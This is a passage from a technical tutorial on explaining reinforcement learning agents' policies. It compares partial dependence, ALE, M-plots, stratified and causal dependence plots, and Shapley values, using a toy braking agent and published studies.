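Since a partial dependence curve can mix visited and unvisited states, judging it means looking at the states and outputs behind it. In the corrupted braking example, the agent visits only the three states in bold, and the network's outputs are wrong in two corners that it never reaches:

| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$ | **0.5** | 0.7 | 0 |
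| $d=2$ | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.7 |
| $d=3$ | 1 | 0.3 | **0.5** |

The partial dependence on distance rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6, even though each extra unit of distance lowers the command by 0.2 outside the two bad corners.

### Checking the background states

The simplest check is a scatter plot of the plotted feature against each of the others. For the braking agent, the plot of distance against speed has three points on a diagonal and none in the corners. If there are too many features to inspect, measuring how strongly each pair is related can help decide which scatter plots to draw first. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* fits a linear model that predicts the feature from one other feature, then takes the square root of the share of variance explained. For two numerical features, this equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation coefficient. The method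 also works if the other feature is categorical, such as road type.

Pairwise correlations miss some relationships. A vehicle that slows for bends in both directions never combines high speed with sharp steering, yet the correlation between its speed and steering angle can be zero because left and right turns cancel out. A scatter plot would show these missing combinations. Relationships among three or more features are harder to see. If an agent receives its stock on hand, its stock on order and their total, the total may correlate only moderately with either part, though the two parts together determine it exactly. A model that predicts the plotted feature from all the others would reveal this.

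The next check is to count the background states near each combination of feature values used to compute the plot. Counting along the plotted feature alone is not enough, because each distance has a third of the braking agent's background states. A histogram under the curve would therefore look fine, even though only three of the nine combinations occur. It's better to count episodes than time steps, since a vehicle waiting at a junction can add hundreds of nearly identical states to one combination.

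With ten features, almost every cell is empty, and it is more informative to measure how far the altered states lie from real ones. Straight-line distance can miss the problem even after rescaling the features. In the log of nine states from the first section, the average state has distance 2 and speed 2. The combination of distance 1 and speed 3 is no farther from it than the combination of distance 1 and speed 1, but the log contains only the latter. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

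$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features. It is 3.0 for both bad corners and at most 1.6 for any state in the log. Because it assumes roughly straight-line relationships, it would not flag the impossible combinations of speed and steering. For those, the distance to the nearest real state is a better measure.

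It also matters which real states the altered states are compared with. If the altered states are far from the states the agent visits, the plot describes situations the agent doesn't encounter. If they are also far from the training states, the network's outputs for them may be unreliable.

### Checking the outputs

Another check is to recalculate the curve with a different background sample. If every state in the sample has speed 2, the braking curve is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which is the right shape. If half the states have speed 1 and half have speed 3, the curve becomes 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and its slope reverses. A new sample can change the slope only if the response to distance depends on speed, so the reversal comes from either a real interaction between distance and speed or bad outputs at some combinations of the two.

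Getting the same curve from two samples is weak evidence that the curve is right. The three visited states and the nine-state log contain the same mix of speeds, so they give the same misleading curve. For a useful comparison, the samples should differ in whichever feature is correlated with the plotted one.

ICE curves can help distinguish interaction from extrapolation if a dot on each curve marks the state's actual value. The state with speed 1 has its dot at distance 1. As the distance grows from there, the command falls from 0.5 to 0.3, then jumps to 1. The state with speed 3 has its dot at distance 3. As the distance shrinks from there, the command rises from 0.5 to 0.7, then drops to 0. Near the dots, every curve falls by 0.2 per unit of distance, and the curves disagree only farther away. Most real interactions would also show up near the dots, so this disagreement probably comes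 from extrapolation.

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, recommends drawing these dots and gives an example where they matter. The model was a random forest trained on 2,000 simulated data points whose two features had a correlation of −0.9. The dots tended to lie on short stretches where the ICE curves rose, and the curves fell elsewhere. At any value of the plotted feature, most curves were far from their dots, so the partial dependence curve was almost flat.

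The problem did not show up in the forest's accuracy on the training data. This forest and a second one with a different setting each explained 95.3% of the variance there, but over a grid that included the empty corners, the first forest's mean squared error was 2.5 times as large as the second's.

### Masking and subgroups

The simplest fix for a two-feature plot is to leave a cell blank if too few episodes come near it. This works best when the correlated features are on the two axes, but it may leave little to look at. For the braking agent, only the three diagonal cells would remain, all showing the same command.

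Some blank cells are worth investigating. A vehicle can be at distance 1 with speed 3, but this agent avoids that state. In a simulator, an analyst can start the vehicle there and watch what the agent does. The network's output of 0 is wrong as a guide to normal driving, but it is what the agent would do in that state. A state with distance 1, speed 3 and a time to collision of 3, however, is impossible.

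A one-feature curve has no cells to mask. Grömping advises against dropping the unrealistic states from each average instead, because that changes what the curve measures. In the braking example, dropping them would leave one state at each distance and produce a flat line at 0.5.

Grömping proposes a *stratified partial dependence plot* instead. It splits the background sample into groups by the correlated feature and draws a separate curve for each group, only over the range of the plotted feature that occurs in that group. Applied to the corrupted policy and the nine-state log, with one group for each speed, it gives:

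| Group | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Speed 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Speed 3 | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

All three curves fall by 0.2 per unit. The bad corners are the two blank cells. With only the three diagonal states, each group would have a single distance, so there would be no curve to draw.

Grömping also applied the method to a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars. Engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90, so an ordinary partial dependence curve would include many unrealistic cars with small engines and high horsepower. Within five groups of similar horsepower, predicted fuel economy fell as displacement rose, most steeply for the least powerful cars and hardly at all for the most powerful. Grouping by horsepower probably also made the cars in each group more alike in weight and number of cylinders, because both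 are correlated with horsepower.

For stratified plots, the analyst has to choose the grouping feature. Regional-effect methods such as REPID and GADGET, which Heiß and colleagues mention, instead search for regions where a feature's effect varies less from case to case. Finding such regions doesn't by itself prevent extrapolation. In the braking example, the curve for speed 1 would still jump to 1 if it continued to distance 3. Regional curves therefore need the same range limits as stratified ones.

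### M-plots

An M-plot shows the average output under conditional averaging:

$$M_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_C) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In practice, it averages over sampled states whose plotted feature is close to $x_S$. At 20 metres, for instance, it might use all the states between 18 and 22 metres. It hardly alters any state, so it avoids extrapolation.

For the corrupted policy, the M-plot for distance is 0.5 at all three distances, even though the agent uses distance. The agent has speed 1 at distance 1, speed 2 at distance 2 and speed 3 at distance 3, so each extra unit of distance, which lowers the command by 0.2, comes with an extra unit of speed, which raises it by 0.2.

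*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) compares this to a regression that leaves out a relevant variable. The remaining variable then absorbs the effect of the missing one. An M-plot correctly describes how hard the agent brakes at each distance on its usual drives, but it can't separate the effects of distance and speed.

### ALE plots

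Apley and Zhu's own method, the accumulated local effects plot or ALE plot, also stays close to observed states, but it averages *changes* in the output:

1. Divide the plotted feature's range into intervals.
2. For each background state in an interval, query the policy with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, keeping everything else the same, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
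4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its average over the background states is zero.

If $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$ are the interval endpoints, $n_k$ is the number of states in interval $k$, and $k(x_S)$ is the interval that contains $x_S$, then

$$\widehat{ALE}_S(x_S) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x_S)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,x_S^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \Big[f\big(z_k, x_C^{(i)}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)}\big)\Big] - c$$

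The constant $c$ does the final shift. For a smooth function and very narrow intervals, the differences become slopes and the sum becomes an integral:

$$ALE_S(x_S) = \int_{z_0}^{x_S} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(z, X_C)}{\partial z} \,\Big|\, X_S = z\right] dz - c$$

For the corrupted policy, the natural interval endpoints are the distances 1, 2 and 3. The interval from 1 to 2 contains the visited state with distance 2 and speed 2. At that speed, the policy's command is 0.7 at distance 1 and 0.5 at distance 2, a difference of −0.2. The interval from 2 to 3 contains the state with distance 3 and speed 3, and its difference is also 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Starting from zero at distance 1, the running totals are 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Subtracting their average gives +0.2, 0 and −0.2, which matches the original formula. The effect of speed cancels because both queries in each subtraction use the same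 speed.

The three methods query different cells of the table:

| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$ | PD, M | PD, ALE | PD |
| $d=2$ | PD | PD, M, ALE | PD, ALE |
| $d=3$ | PD | PD | PD, M, ALE |

Only partial dependence uses the two bad corners, but ALE also uses two states that the agent never visits, each one step from the diagonal. ALE gives the right answer because the network still follows the original formula in those two states. If the network output 0.3 instead of 0.7 in both of them, the ALE curve would rise, although the agent would drive exactly as before.

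Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots need two policy queries per background state for one feature and four for a pair, regardless of the number of intervals. With 1,000 states and 20 grid values per feature, ALE needs 2,000 queries for one feature and 4,000 for a pair, while partial dependence needs 20,000 and 400,000.

### Tests with known answers

Apley and Zhu tested all three plots on a regression tree fitted to 200 artificial data points, which were scattered narrowly around the line $x_2 = x_1$ and had the outcome $x_1 + x_2^2$. At small values of $x_1$, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it averaged in the tree's predictions from a corner with no data, where they were much too high. The M-plots for the two features were nearly identical, since each combined the effects of both features. The ALE curves closely followed the true effects, a line for $x_1$ and a parabola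 for $x_2$.

They then added noise to the outcome and trained a small neural network on each of 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

In their real-data example, Apley and Zhu use a neural network to predict hourly bike rentals from 17,393 hours of data. In the partial dependence plot, predicted rentals keep rising with the "feels like" temperature, even above 40°C. In the ALE plot, they peak at about 26°C and then fall. Nobody knows the true curve, and Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE plot because it agrees with common sense.

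*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) works through an example with exact answers. The feature $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and the output is $1 - x_1 - x_2$ where that is positive and 0 elsewhere.

| Plot for $x_1$ | From 0 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $(1-x_1)^2/2$ | $(1-x_1)^2/2$ |
| M-plot | $1 - 2x_1$ | $0$ |
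| ALE | $c - x_1$ | $c - 0.5$ |

For states that occur, a small increase in $x_1$ alone lowers the output by the same amount when $x_1$ is below 0.5 and has no effect above that, as the ALE curve shows. The M-plot is twice as steep because $x_2$ rises with $x_1$. Partial dependence keeps falling beyond 0.5 because it averages over pairs such as $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, for which the output is still positive. Gkolemis and colleagues call this result incorrect, although the curve is an accurate average of the function, which has no regions where its output is unreliable.

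Recent simulations suggest that the choice of model matters as much as the correlation. Heiß and colleagues compared estimated curves with the true ones for data in which two interacting features had a correlation of 0.9. With well-tuned boosted trees and 1,250 data points, the mean squared error for one of these features was 0.28 using partial dependence and 0.016 using ALE. The errors were 0.005 and 0.002 with a model made of smooth curves and surfaces, which suited the true function. They didn't test neural networks.

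Partial dependence can also be the more accurate method. In simulations in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025), it had the lowest error of the methods compared when the features were independent. When they were correlated, it showed a strong trend for a feature that had no effect, although ALE varied more between repetitions. The correlated setting is labelled "low dependence", but its construction implies a correlation of about 0.94 between the first feature and each of the others.

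### Two-feature ALE plots

For a pair of features, ALE measures how much the effect of one changes when the other changes. In a cell that runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ in one feature and from $w_{m-1}$ to $w_m$ in the other, it averages this quantity over the states in the cell:

$$\big[f(z_k, w_m) - f(z_{k-1}, w_m)\big] - \big[f(z_k, w_{m-1}) - f(z_{k-1}, w_{m-1})\big]$$

The unplotted features, omitted here for brevity, keep their values from each state. The method adds up the cell averages across the grid, then subtracts each plotted feature's separate effect and the overall average. This leaves only the interaction between the two features. The original braking policy, $0.5 + 0.2(v-d)$, has no interaction, so its plot is zero everywhere.

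A reader who mistakes a two-feature ALE plot for a two-feature partial dependence plot can badly misjudge how hard the policy brakes. In the earlier example with wet and dry roads, the policy's average braking commands were 0.2 for far and slow, 0.4 for far and fast, 0.4 for near and slow, and 1.0 for near and fast. The corresponding two-feature ALE values are +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, the same as the interaction residuals of the partial dependence plot, so the gentlest and hardest braking both appear as +0.1.

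Apley and Zhu describe a similar way to misread the interaction plot for the bike model. Around midnight, the plot rises as the weather gets worse because bad weather reduces predicted rentals less at midnight than it does on average. The model doesn't predict more rentals in bad weather at any hour. Adding back the two single-feature curves and the average prediction produces a surface on which a rise does mean more predicted rentals.

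Correlated features leave many cells empty. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* suggests greying out these cells or copying the value of the nearest cell that has data. Greying out is safer because a copied value looks like a measurement. For the corrupted policy and its three visited states, two of the four cells contain a state, and both have a value of zero. The other two cells are empty, and each has a bad corner. The plot therefore shows no interaction in the cells with data, whereas the squared H-statistic over all nine combinations was 0.82.

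### Choosing the intervals

Narrow intervals keep the queries close to real states but leave few states in each. Heiß and colleagues show that the sampling variance of an ALE curve grows roughly in proportion to $K/n$, where $K$ is the number of intervals, while that of partial dependence is proportional to $1/n$. They also compared curves calculated from all 1,250 data points with curves from 250 held-out points, using 100 grid points and trees that they had deliberately overfitted. For one feature, the total variance of the ALE curve rose from 0.10 to 0.60, but that of partial dependence only from 0.23 to 0.24. (In the held-out version, the trees also had less data to learn from.)

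This sensitivity matters for agents because 10,000 similar time steps may provide only as much information as about 50 independent states, which leaves two or three for each of 20 intervals. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, points out that error bars are also difficult to compute, because each resample of the data has its own quantiles and therefore its own intervals, so the resulting curves can't be combined. Setting the intervals once, from the full dataset, solves this problem.

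Wide intervals bring back extrapolation. In an example from Gkolemis and colleagues, a function behaves normally only where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by less than 0.5, so any wider interval can move a state out of this region.

Discrete features cause the same trouble because their intervals can't be narrower than the gap between two values. In the nine-state log, the braking agent is sometimes at distance 2 with speed 3. To calculate the difference for that state, ALE moves it to distance 1, which is one of the bad corners. The difference is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, and the ALE curve becomes 0, +0.1 and −0.1 instead of +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Moving each state up to the next distance instead of down gives a different curve, +0.1, −0.1 and 0. Leaving out differences that involve a combination missing from the log restores the right answer in both cases.

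DALE, the method that Gkolemis and colleagues propose, avoids moving states at all. It calculates the slope of the output at each real state, averages the slopes within each interval, multiplies by the interval's width and adds up the results:

$$\widehat{DALE}_S(x_S) = \Delta x \sum_{k=1}^{k(x_S)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,x_S^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_S}\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

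For a neural network, DALE computes the slopes for every feature in one pass over the data, and changing the number of intervals requires no new queries. It suits smooth outputs such as a brake command or a Q-value. It fails for a greedy action, whose slope is zero except at the jumps. It can also miss a very steep change in an action probability if the change falls between the sampled states.

RHALE, another extension, changes where the intervals begin and end. Okoli explains that ordinary quantile intervals are set without regard to how much the effect varies among the states inside them. If an agent responds strongly to distance below 10 metres and not at all above it, the plot would show a moderate response throughout an interval from 5 to 15 metres. RHALE takes into account the standard deviation of the effect within each possible interval when it sets the boundaries.

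ALE adds up changes from left to right, so it needs an order, and categories such as the colour of a traffic light have no natural one. Apley and Zhu order categories by how similar they are in the other features, but a different order can change the curve. ALE also can't show anything beyond the observed range. *NObSP* (2026) adds that ALE is sensitive near points where the slope of the output changes abruptly, and many neural networks have such points throughout.

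### Joining different groups of states

Each interval of an ALE curve uses different states, so the whole curve may not match the policy's response in any one of them. For the interacting policy, $0.1\,v\,(4-d)$, and the three diagonal states, the difference is −0.2 in the interval from distance 1 to 2, where the state has speed 2, and −0.3 in the next, where the state has speed 3. The curve therefore falls by 0.5 in total, but at the three states' speeds the command falls by 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 over the same range. For this reason, Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the result of varying one feature over its whole range while fixing the others.

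ICE curves would reveal such differences, but ALE has no equivalent because each state contributes to only one interval. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) instead adds up individual local effects along paths through the data without averaging them first, which produces a collection of curves. The method is meant to measure how important each feature is.

Grömping raises a more basic objection to ALE, which assigns part of an interaction to the single-feature curves when features are correlated. Apley and Zhu acknowledge this with the example $x_1 x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is zero everywhere, but the ALE curve is a parabola, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(x_1^2 - 1)$. Grömping considers this a serious defect and recommends partial dependence with ICE curves, stratified if necessary. Apley and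 Zhu think the dispute matters little in practice, since nobody should interpret single-feature curves alone when there is a strong interaction.

Both curves are accurate, but they measure different things. If $\rho$ is close to 1, $x_2$ is usually positive when $x_1$ is positive, so increasing $x_1$ usually raises the output in the states that occur. The parabola shows this local response, while the flat line shows the average over all combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, where positive and negative effects cancel. If an agent's network extrapolates badly, the local response is safer to estimate, but a strong interaction still needs a stratified or two-feature plot.

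### Matching the plot to the situation

If features always move together, *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* advises against studying them separately at all. For the braking agent on its diagonal, one would change distance and speed together and find that the command stays at 0.5. (Causal dependence plots go further by letting other features respond to a change as they would in the world.)

| Situation | Suitable plot |
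|---|---|
| The feature is nearly independent of the others | Partial dependence with ICE curves |
| Two features are correlated with each other but hardly with the rest | Two-feature partial dependence over that pair, with empty cells masked |
| The feature is correlated with another and may interact with it | Stratified partial dependence, limited to each group's observed range |
| The feature is correlated with several others, and there are many episodes | ALE, or DALE if the output is smooth |
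| Only the interaction between two features is of interest | Two-feature ALE |
| The question is what the agent usually does at each value | M-plot |
| The features always move together | A single curve that changes them together |

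## What the plot says about causes and consequences

Readers often use a partial dependence plot to forecast what would happen if the plotted feature changed in the real world, but the forecast can be wrong because other features may change too. Suppose the braking agent also senses whether the road is wet, and its command is $0.5 + 0.2(v-d)$, plus 0.1 on a wet road. The partial dependence on road condition rises by 0.1 from dry to wet. But if traffic slows in the rain, so that the vehicle travels 1 unit slower, the lower speed reduces the command by 0.2. The agent therefore brakes 0.1 more gently when it starts to rain, although the plot shows it braking harder.

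Both numbers are right. The plot shows what the network outputs if someone overwrites one input and leaves the rest alone. A forecast also has to include how the other features respond to the rain. Neither number shows whether the vehicle will crash more often, because that depends on what happens over the following steps.

### Conditions for a causal reading

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2021) shows that Friedman's formula has the same form as the back-door adjustment, which estimates the effect of an intervention from data collected without an experiment. A partial dependence plot can therefore show how a feature affects an outcome in the world if the model predicts that outcome well and the unplotted features satisfy the back-door criterion.

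*Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* states this criterion for a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. No unplotted feature may be a consequence of the plotted one, and the unplotted features together must block every path between the plotted feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the plotted feature. Roughly, the plot must average over the common causes of the plotted feature and the outcome, but not over anything the plotted feature affects. Data alone generally can't show whether this holds, so the analyst needs to know how the system works. The rain example fails the criterion because rain affects speed, which the plot averages over.

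A missing common cause can badly distort a plot of predicted reward. Suppose a vehicle earns a total reward of 10, minus 1 if it drives fast and minus 6 if there is fog. Fog is present in 80% of the slow states and 20% of the fast ones. If the agent can't sense fog, an accurate critic predicts 5.2 for slow states and 7.8 for fast ones. The plot then shows predicted reward rising by 2.6 when the vehicle drives fast, although driving fast lowers the reward by 1. If the inputs included fog, an accurate critic's plot would show the correct drop of 1.

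Fog can't distort a plot of the brake command in this way, because the policy computes the command only from its inputs. The plot shows exactly how overwriting an input changes the command, on average over the background sample.

### Letting the other features respond

In a causal model, a change to one variable spreads along the arrows to the variables downstream of it, as *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) uses such a model to determine what happens to the unplotted features. The causal model only has to cover how the inputs affect one another, because the analyst can get the output from the trained network.

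The causal model for the braking agent might contain only the rule that a wet road lowers speed by 1. In one background state, the road is dry, the distance is 2, the speed is 3 and the command is 0.7. Partial dependence makes the road wet but keeps the speed at 3, which gives a command of 0.8. A *total dependence plot*, one of several types that Loftus and colleagues define, also lowers the speed to 2, which gives 0.6. The vehicle was faster than average before the change, and it stays faster than average for a wet road. Repeating this for every background state produces a set of individual curves, like ICE curves, and their average.

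Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated data on parental income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' starting salary $S$. Apart from random noise,

$$F = 2P^3, \qquad S = F - P^2$$

Suppose income affects salary both directly and through funding. Raising income from 0 to 1 lowers salary by 1 if funding stays the same. If funding responds, it adds 2, so salary rises by 1 overall. Partial dependence and ICE curves provably show the direct effect on the model's prediction, with funding unchanged.

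The direct effect on a prediction can still differ from the direct effect in the world. A random forest trained on these data produced a direct-effect curve for income that rose where the true curve fell. The training data probably included too few cases of high income with low funding for the forest to separate the two features, which is the same extrapolation problem.

The accuracy of a total dependence plot depends on its causal model. If rain actually slows traffic by 0.5 instead of 1, the two effects on the brake command cancel and the correct curve is flat. The causal diagrams that Loftus and colleagues use can't contain loops. This isn't a problem for the supervised models they consider, but an agent's speed affects its braking, which affects its speed, so the diagram needs separate variables for speed now and speed at the next step. With a simulator, it is often easier to change the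 weather and run the agent than to build such a diagram.

### The dispute over impossible inputs

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should use combinations of inputs that never occur. Much of the argument concerns SHAP, where marginal averaging is often called "interventional" and conditional averaging "observational".

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal averaging on causal grounds. An analyst can change the number in the network's speed input without changing the vehicle's actual speed. This does not affect the other inputs, so the average should leave them as they were. Conditional averaging changes them too, and so treats association as causation.

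Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite position for risk management, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They object that marginal averaging evaluates the model at points far from real data and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

Beechey and colleagues add two arguments about agents. The first is that marginal averaging's guarantee of giving no credit to features the model never uses rarely applies, because a neural network usually makes some use of every input. The second is that a policy's output has no meaningful interpretation when the combination of inputs doesn't correspond to any valid state. They still allow that the choice may depend on the user.

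In the corrupted braking policy, the network outputs 0 at distance 1 and speed 3, a state the agent never reaches. Janzing and his co-authors would be right to include that 0 in a description of the network, but it doesn't belong in a description of the agent's usual driving, so their critics would be right too. The two sides mostly disagree about which description people want.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a similar conclusion from two applications to real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that neither kind of averaging is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. In a study of gene expression in blood cancer that aimed to learn about the biology, conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables, according to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023). An engineer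 investigating why a network gives a strange output needs marginal values, because conditional values could attribute the output to an input that the network doesn't use.

Conditional averaging also requires the analyst to estimate how the unknown features are distributed for every combination of known ones, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names as the method's main disadvantage. If the estimate is poor, the explanation does not accurately describe either the model or the data.

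### Testing an agent for unfamiliar conditions

States that an agent has never visited can still occur after deployment. Suppose the speed sensor sticks at 3 while the vehicle slowly approaches an obstacle. At distance 1, the corrupted policy receives the input for which it outputs 0, and stops braking. An M-plot of normal driving leaves that input out, and the partial dependence curve averages the 0 with other outputs and shows only the average, 0.4.

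It makes more sense to choose unfamiliar inputs deliberately. Testers can list plausible faults and changes in the environment, look at each output separately, and run the agent in a simulator to see what follows. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) suggests but doesn't run such a test for an agent that orders blood platelets. The analyst would alter the recorded stock levels to mimic counting errors, then recalculate the probability of running out of platelets.

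Whether an unusual combination of inputs is worth testing depends on whether a fault could produce it. If the software calculates time to collision from the distance and speed inputs, a stuck speed sensor can't make that time contradict them. But if the time comes from a separate device, the contradiction could occur and is worth testing.

### The same choice in Shapley values

Shapley values divide one output among the features by asking how much the average output changes as each feature becomes known. The answer depends on which features were already known, so the method averages over all subsets of them:

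$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[a(C \cup \{i\}) - a(C)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $a(C)$ is the average output when only the features in $C$ are known. With two features, the formula is the plain average of two changes.

When an agent follows the original braking policy, without the road sensor, and visits only the three diagonal states, its average command is 0.5. The command at distance 1 and speed 1 is also 0.5. With marginal averaging, fixing the distance at 1 first raises the average from 0.5 to 0.7, and fixing it after the speed raises the average from 0.3 to 0.5. Both changes are 0.2, so the short distance gets a credit of +0.2. The same calculation gives the low speed a credit of −0.2.

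A causal version instead lets features respond to each other. The agent slows down because the obstacle is near, so setting the distance to 1 also sets the speed to 1, but setting the speed leaves the distance alone. The table gives the credits for distance and speed, in that order:

| Averaging | Original policy | Corrupted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.20, −0.20 | −0.10, +0.10 |
| Causal | +0.10, −0.10 | −0.05, +0.05 |
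| Conditional | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The bad corners reverse both the marginal and the causal values, just as they reversed the partial dependence curve. The causal values are affected because setting the speed to 1 without changing the distance still queries the policy at the corner at distance 3. A causal model of the features therefore doesn't prevent extrapolation. The conditional values avoid extrapolation, but they are zero for both policies because the command never varies in the visited states.

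Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared marginal and causal Shapley values for a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy's eight inputs include three joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever. Moving a joint changes those distances, so marginal averaging can combine joint angles and distances that are physically inconsistent. For the causal version, they ordered the inputs so that earlier ones can affect later ones. The target angle came first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

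Remman and colleagues explained the policy's actions at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. During the pull, marginal values gave the two distances more than half of the total credit for three of the four actions. Causal values gave the joint angles more credit. Remman and colleagues consider this result closer to human intuition because the agent controls the joints directly.

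This is weak evidence that the causal version is better. Remman and colleagues didn't test the explanations on users, and the shift towards the joints follows largely from placing them earlier in the causal order. For the grasp, the causal values ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, which they find curious because the arm needs that angle to grasp the lever. Their software also required assumptions they knew were doubtful, such as that the joint angles affect the gripper opening.

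### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues calculate separate Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. For behaviour and predictions, they use conditional averages of the action probabilities and of the estimated reward. For outcomes, they calculate the reward the agent gets when it has to act without the missing information. The agent uses the averaged action probabilities whenever it is in the state under study and its normal policy everywhere else.

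Tic-tac-toe shows why outcomes and predictions need separate definitions. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected reward is zero in every state. No square helps predict the reward, so every square gets a prediction value of zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent loses unless it blocks. The opponent's two marks then get the highest outcome values, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

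A dice game gives the arithmetic for predictions. The agent holds two dice and can re-roll either, both or neither. After each action the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent wins 1 if the dice total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With neither die known, the predicted reward is 0.66. For a roll of 3 and 6, the predictions are:

| Known dice | Predicted reward |
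|---|---|
| Neither | 0.66 |
| Only the 3 | 0.45 |
| Only the 6 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.67 |

The Shapley values are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6. Across all the states of the game, a die has a negative value exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. That match is specific to this game. A prediction value shows how a feature changes the forecast, but it doesn't generally explain the action.

In the Taxi game, an agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Information can even make the right action less likely. In one state where the taxi still has to fetch the passenger, the destination has a small negative behaviour value. Beechey and colleagues suggest that an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location might drive towards the destination too early.

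These values explain single states, and averaging them doesn't summarise the policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour values and prediction values each average to zero over the visited states, however much the policy uses the feature. Plotting the values against the feature avoids this cancellation.

Computing exact Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and each one requires an average over the states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values. To explain behaviour, they train one network to predict the original policy's action probabilities from states in which random features are replaced by a placeholder. Several states can become identical once features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average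 of their action probabilities, which is the conditional average the method needs. A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features at once, so explaining a new state takes little extra computation.

The method trains on states from the agent's own runs, so it never queries the policy on an impossible state. Beechey and Şimşek prove that it gives exact values if the networks are flexible enough and reach the best possible fit, but only for states that the agent visits. Estimating outcomes is harder, because every combination of a state and a subset of features defines a different policy with its own reward. Beechey and Şimşek use a single network for all of these policies, with the state and the subset as extra inputs.

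### From single decisions to whole trajectories

An outcome value measures the effect of losing information in one state, but a faulty sensor affects every state, and the effects can build up or cancel out over time. Suppose the braking vehicle rolls down a long slope that adds 0.3 to its speed at every step, while the brake subtracts the command from the speed. With no obstacle near, the distance input stays at 3. The vehicle settles at speed 2, where the command is also 0.3.

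If the speed sensor then starts to read 1 unit too low, the command drops by 0.2, as the partial dependence plot would suggest. The vehicle speeds up, the reading rises, and the agent brakes harder again. Eventually the vehicle travels at speed 3, the sensor reads 2, and the command is back at 0.3. In the long run the fault has no effect on the command but makes the vehicle 1 unit faster, which no plot of single decisions would show.

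Gross uses a simulated blood bank based on Dutch data to calculate long-run effects for the platelet agent. Platelets last only about five days, so the agent has to avoid both running out and overstocking. Its inputs include the day of the week, any pending order and the stock at each of five ages. On weekdays it can order up to 30 units, if there is room to store them.

The COOL-MC software starts from the initial state and follows every possible level of demand under the trained policy. This produces a network of 5,209 reachable states, compared with about 1.7 million in the full problem. A model checker then uses the transition probabilities to calculate a 2.9% chance that the blood bank runs out within 200 steps, or 100 days, since each day takes one step for the order and one for the demand. The result is exact for the simulated blood bank, with no sampling error from rollouts.

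To measure how much the policy depends on an input, Gross disconnects it from the network, which has the same effect as fixing it at zero in every state. COOL-MC then recomputes the reachable states, because the altered policy places different orders and so reaches different stock levels. Disconnecting the freshest stock raises the probability of running out by 1,048%, from 2.9% to about 33%. Disconnecting the next freshest raises it by 883%, to about 29%. Disconnecting the day of the week or either of the two oldest stock levels lowers the probability slightly.

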